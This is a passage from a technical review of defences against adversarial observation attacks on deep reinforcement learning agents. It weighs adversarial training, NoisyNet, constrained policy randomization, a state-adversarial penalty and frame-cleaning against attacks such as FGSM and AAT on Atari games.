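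They suggested varying how much the victim explores. The attack becomes more reliable as the victim makes fewer random moves, so a DQN could make more of them whenever its performance drops. In a game with three actions, raising the share of random moves from 10% to 50% would reduce the attacker's control over each action from 93% to 67%. But random moves reduce reward, and the altered frames would still corrupt the learning targets.

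### Recovery from attacks during training

Behzadan and Munir reported more hopeful results later in 2017, in their follow-up *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*. They trained DQNs on Pong and Breakout until the return was near its best, then began altering each observation with a fixed probability. The attacker used untargeted FGSM with the victim's own weights and changed no pixel by more than 0.004, about one brightness level. The return fell and then recovered when the attacker altered 20% or 40% of the observations, but it had not recovered by the end of the experiment when the attacker altered 80% or all of them.

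Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the replay memory holds enough altered frames for the random training batches to represent them. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents did not recover when the attacker altered every frame, which fills the memory with altered frames fastest. The victim may also need enough unaltered experience to keep its Q-values accurate. Each transition contains two observations, so if the attacker alters each one independently with a probability of 40%, 36% of transitions contain no altered frame. At 80%, only 4% do. Recovery begins to fail somewhere between 40% and 80%, but Behzadan and Munir did not test any values in between.

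After training, the researchers tested the agents without an attack. Those that had recovered during training played almost as well as an agent trained without interference, while those trained at attack rates of 80% or 100% played far worse. The researchers then altered every frame with FGSM, with the same limit as before. Agents trained under attack did better than ordinarily trained agents but were only partly protected. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that this kind of training raised the Pong score under attack from −21 to −5, still far from the maximum of 21.

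The original induction test did not show whether a losing victim had learned a different policy or had a sound one that the attacker overrode in each new frame. Here the victim played poorly even after the attack stopped, so at least some of the damage was in its weights. But untargeted FGSM does not push the victim towards any particular policy, so this is evidence that the attack spoiled learning, not that it induced a policy.

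Recovery makes policy induction harder. The victim keeps learning from true rewards. If it can correct its Q-values while the attacker alters 40% of its observations, an attacker who can alter only a minority of them will probably struggle to make a bad policy last. The attacker in this experiment even had the victim's current weights, which a black-box attacker can only approximate with a surrogate.

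However, the follow-up attacked only victims that could already play well. The DQN in the original induction test was just starting to learn and had no good policy to return to. The follow-up also did not test a targeted attack, which always pushes the victim towards the same policy and might be harder to recover from than an attack that only pushes it away from its preferred action.

### Noisy weights

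In 2018, Behzadan and Munir tried a defence that keeps changing the victim's weights at random. It uses NoisyNet, a design that other researchers had developed to improve exploration. Each weight in the network's fully connected layers, which follow the convolutional ones, is

$$\theta = \mu + \sigma \xi$$

where $\xi$ is random noise with a mean of zero. Training adjusts both the central value $\mu$ and the amount of noise $\sigma$. The agent draws new noise repeatedly during training and takes the action with the highest value under the current draw. It explores because its weights change, so it does not need separate random moves.

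Behzadan and Munir expected fewer adversarial inputs to transfer because a surrogate can't match weights that keep changing. They also expected better exploration to produce a value function that generalizes better and is harder to mislead.

However, noise alone does not reliably prevent transfer. In the linear example, the surrogate's perturbation lowered victim A's preference for UP by 0.25, enough to overcome a gap of 0.2. Suppose the gap stays fixed, but noise in A's weights makes this shift vary normally with a standard deviation of 0.1. The perturbation then works about 69% of the time instead of always. But a weaker perturbation with an average shift of 0.15, which would always fail without noise, now works about 31% of the time. Noise therefore helps the victim against perturbations whose average shift exceeds the gap and hurts it against weaker ones. A more general benefit would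 have to come from training, for example if training with noisy weights leads the network to keep its Q-values further apart.

The researchers trained two ordinary DQNs and two NoisyNet agents for each of three Atari games: Enduro, Assault and one that the paper calls "Blackout", presumably Breakout. FGSM could change each pixel by at most 1/255. In all three games, test-time attacks did less damage to the NoisyNet agents than to the ordinary DQNs, whether the attacker had direct access to the victim or used a surrogate model. The training-time test used the original policy induction attack, starting once the victim's Q-values had begun to converge. The ordinary DQNs' performance deteriorated in every game. The NoisyNet agents' performance deteriorated much less, and in Assault the attack barely affected them. The paper presents these results in graphs, without exact figures.

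These results are stronger evidence for the robustness of NoisyNet agents than for the claim that noise blocks transfer. The agents also withstood direct attacks better, so they may have been harder to fool with any perturbation. To isolate the effect on transfer, a researcher would have to compare the two kinds of agent by how much of the direct attack's damage remains when the attacker uses a surrogate.

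They also conflict with the 2017 follow-up, in which Behzadan and Munir compared the same two designs. During the training-time attacks, NoisyNet agents fell to a lower return than ordinary DQNs but began to recover sooner. In every test-time comparison, they did worse than the ordinary DQNs. The FGSM limit was nearly the same in both studies. Most of the agents in the 2017 comparison had trained under attack, so noise might help an agent with ordinary training but not one that has already adapted to perturbations. Chance differences between a few trained agents could also explain the conflict.

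### Random actions against imitation

Behzadan and Hsu, who had built surrogates from recordings of a victim's play, proposed a defence that makes the recordings less useful. The victim would sometimes take a random action, but only if that action reduced its reward by less than a tolerable amount. They called this constrained randomization of policy (CRoP) and did not test it.

Their printed algorithm does the reverse of what they describe. It admits an alternative action $a'$ alongside the best action $a$ when

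$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') \geq \Omega_{max}$$

where $\Omega_{max}$ is the maximum tolerable loss. Suppose the Q-values for UP, STAY and DOWN are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the tolerable loss is 0.35. Choosing STAY costs 0.3 and choosing DOWN costs 0.4, so the victim should sometimes take STAY and never take DOWN. The printed rule admits DOWN and excludes STAY. Since the algorithm then picks at random among the admitted actions, the victim would take DOWN, its worst action, half the time.

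The reversed sign is probably a slip. *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2021) gives the correct inequality. There, the victim takes its usual action with probability $\delta$, and otherwise picks at random among the alternatives with an estimated loss below $\rho$. If there are none, it takes its usual action. The expected loss per step is at most $(1-\delta)\rho$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.02$, randomizing over a thousand steps would reduce the expected return by at most 10 points, provided the Q-values are accurate.

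Piazza and Behzadan tested this rule on Breakout, CartPole and Space Invaders by training imitators on recordings of randomized victims. Early in training, these imitators generally scored lower than imitators of ordinary victims. Piazza and Behzadan did not test whether adversarial inputs crafted on the imitators transferred less well. A poor imitator may still be good enough for an attacker, since surrogates built from only 1,000 recorded steps of CartPole were enough to identify which actions would make the pole fall.

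CRoP also does not protect against an attacker who trains a surrogate in the environment without watching the victim, as Huang and colleagues did in 2017. It does not make the victim less predictable at decisive moments either, which are the moments a timed attack targets. When the best action is worth much more than the others, every alternative's value is at least $\rho$ lower, so the victim always takes its usual action.

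### Penalizing changes of action

Zhang, Chen and colleagues argued that adding adversarial inputs to the replay memory often makes training unstable or gives little protection against strong attacks. They first modeled the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The environment stays in its true state $s$, but the victim sees a state $\hat{s}$ that the attacker picks from a set $B(s)$ of permitted alterations. For a game, $B(s)$ could contain every frame within $\varepsilon$ of the true one.

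In this model, acting at random can be better than any fixed choice of actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give an example with three states in which the attacker can make one state look like another. A policy that is optimal without an attack earns nothing, because the attacker makes it choose the wrong action in every state. A random policy still earns some reward, because its actions don't depend on the observed state. Some problems of this kind also have no single policy that is best in every state.

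They then proved a limit on how much reward an attack can cost a victim with fixed weights:

$$\max_s \left[V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}_\pi(s)\right] \leq \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\right)$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the victim's expected discounted return without an attack and $\tilde{V}_\pi$ is its return under the worst possible one. $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how much the alteration changes the victim's action probabilities, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. The constant is

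$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{max}$$

where $R_{max}$ is the size of the largest reward.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is 19,802 times $R_{max}$. The discounted return always lies between $-100R_{max}$ and $100R_{max}$, so no attack could reduce it by more than $200R_{max}$, and the theorem adds information only when $D_{TV}$ is below about 0.01. For a DQN that always takes its highest-valued action, $D_{TV}$ is either 0 or 1, so the theorem gives a useful guarantee only if no permitted alteration changes the action in any state. Its practical value is as a reason to penalize changes of action during training.

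For a DQN, such a penalty has to keep the same action on top throughout $B(s)$. If the clean frame favours action $a^*$, a suitable penalty is

$$\max\left\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \left[\max_{b \neq a^*} Q(\hat{s}, b) - Q(\hat{s}, a^*)\right],\; -c\right\}$$

where $c$ is a small margin. Training adds this term, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual squared error. Suppose the clean frame favours UP, but the worst permitted frame gives UP a value of 0.35 and DOWN 0.45. The penalty is 0.10, and training pushes the two values apart until UP leads by at least $c$ even in that frame. After that, the penalty stays at $-c$ and no longer affects the weights. To find the worst frame, the training procedure can attack its own network with a method such as PGD, or it can calculate limits on the Q-values across the whole of $B(s)$.

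In principle, training on the worst perturbation within a chosen limit protects against transferred inputs as well as direct ones, because a perturbation made using a surrogate can be no worse if it stays within that limit. This works only if training finds the worst perturbation, and only for states similar to those in training. It also doesn't cover perturbations outside the limit, such as JSMA's when the limit allows only a small change to each pixel.

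The penalty offers little protection against the original policy induction attack, which alters frames while the victim is learning. Training with the penalty would make the network keep whatever action it rates highest in the altered frame, even if the attacker caused that rating.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested their approach on ten tasks, including Atari games, and reported that it made DQNs and two other kinds of agent much more robust to strong white-box attacks. In some tasks, it also improved performance when there was no attack.

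The penalty applies equally to every change of action, although many changes do not reduce the reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) instead proposes training the agent and an attacker alternately. The attacker learns which perturbations reduce the return most, and the agent trains against them.

### Hidden gradients

A defence can pass a white-box test without making the victim any harder to fool. Suppose someone multiplies all of a DQN's Q-values by 1,000. The agent plays exactly as before, because the highest value is still the highest. But values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 for UP, DOWN and STAY become 600, 200 and 300. The softmax in the FGSM loss then gives DOWN a probability of about $e^{-400}$ and STAY about $e^{-300}$, both of which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. UP gets a probability of 1, and the gradient of the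 loss becomes

$$\nabla_s J = \nabla_s Q(s,\text{UP}) - \nabla_s Q(s,\text{UP}) = 0$$

FGSM changes nothing when applied to the rescaled DQN, so the victim appears immune. An attacker can still get usable gradients from a surrogate with Q-values of ordinary size, and any input that would have fooled the original DQN also fools the rescaled one.

The rescaling hides the gradient from one attack but does not move the decision boundary. A careful white-box attacker would divide the Q-values by 1,000 or use a different loss. Defensive distillation gave image classifiers similarly misleading protection against direct attacks.

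Comparing white-box and transferred attacks can expose this problem. A white-box attacker can ignore the victim's weights and use a surrogate, so the best white-box attack must do at least as much damage as the best transferred one. If transferred inputs do more damage at the same $\varepsilon$, the white-box test was too weak. The digit classifiers that Papernot and colleagues trained on small perturbations showed this pattern.

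Behzadan and Munir's 2017 follow-up can't rule out hidden gradients, because they trained and tested the DQNs using single-step FGSM with direct access to the networks. The agents may have learned to make a single gradient step misleading without becoming much harder to fool. Their NoisyNet study is more convincing on this point because it included transferred inputs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used several white-box attacks, including two that don't rely on the value estimates the agent learned in training. This makes hidden gradients a less likely explanation for their results, but it would have been useful to test transferred inputs too.

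### Defended agents against newer attacks

He et al. tested defended agents against nine attacks, including their own, AAT. All their results for defended agents come from Pong. They tried three ways of training the victim: adversarial training, the state-adversarial penalty, and a method that treats attack and defence as a game and solves for the best strategies. They also tried cleaning the frame before it reaches the victim, either with a median filter, which smooths the image, or with MimicDiffusion, which reconstructs it using a generative model. The table gives the DQN's average scores.

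| Attack | Adversarial training | State-adversarial penalty | Game-based training | Median filter | MimicDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17.88 | 18.88 | 17.96 | 18.18 | 19.48 |
| FGSM | 16.08 | 17.38 | 16.63 | 17.65 | 18.74 |
| EDGE | 10.12 | 13.42 | 12.42 | 16.70 | 16.98 |
| PA-AD | −4.67 | −1.41 | −6.21 | 9.43 | 13.57 |
| AdvRL-GAN | −3.56 | −2.27 | −9.56 | 3.41 | 4.54 |
| AAT | −10.21 | −8.21 | −9.74 | 2.97 | 5.43 |

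He et al. do not specify whether these attacks had direct access to the victim or used a surrogate, and the interpretation of the FGSM result depends on which it was. Direct FGSM had reduced the undefended DQN's score to −20.31, so if the attacks were direct, a score of 16.08 after adversarial training would show an excellent defence. But transferred FGSM had left the undefended DQN with 18.38, so if the attacks were transferred, adversarial training gave no protection against FGSM, and the DQN scored slightly lower than it would have without the defence.

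The AAT results are less ambiguous, because AAT had reduced the undefended DQN's score to −20.96 directly and −18.34 through a surrogate. Whichever kind of attack the table shows, the three training methods raised the score by roughly 8 to 13 points, but the DQN still lost.

The penalty worked better for some other victims. With it, AAT reduced the A3C agent's score only to −1.48 and the PPO agent's to −3.24. PA-AD did more harm than AAT to the A3C agent with the penalty, reducing its score to −3.41.

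The defended agents may also have faced larger perturbations than they had trained for. AAT could use perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.5, but He and colleagues do not report the limit used in the defensive training. If the penalty covered changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, the largest perturbation it covered would have a length of $168/255$, or about 0.66, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1. In that case, AAT's success would not show that the penalty fails against perturbations within the training limit.

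Cleaning the frames protected the DQN better than any of the three training methods. Under AAT, the DQN still beat its opponent by about 3 points with the median filter and 5 with MimicDiffusion. But He and colleagues do not report testing an attacker who knew about the cleaning. Such an attacker could put the same filter in front of its surrogate and search for perturbations that the filter does not remove.
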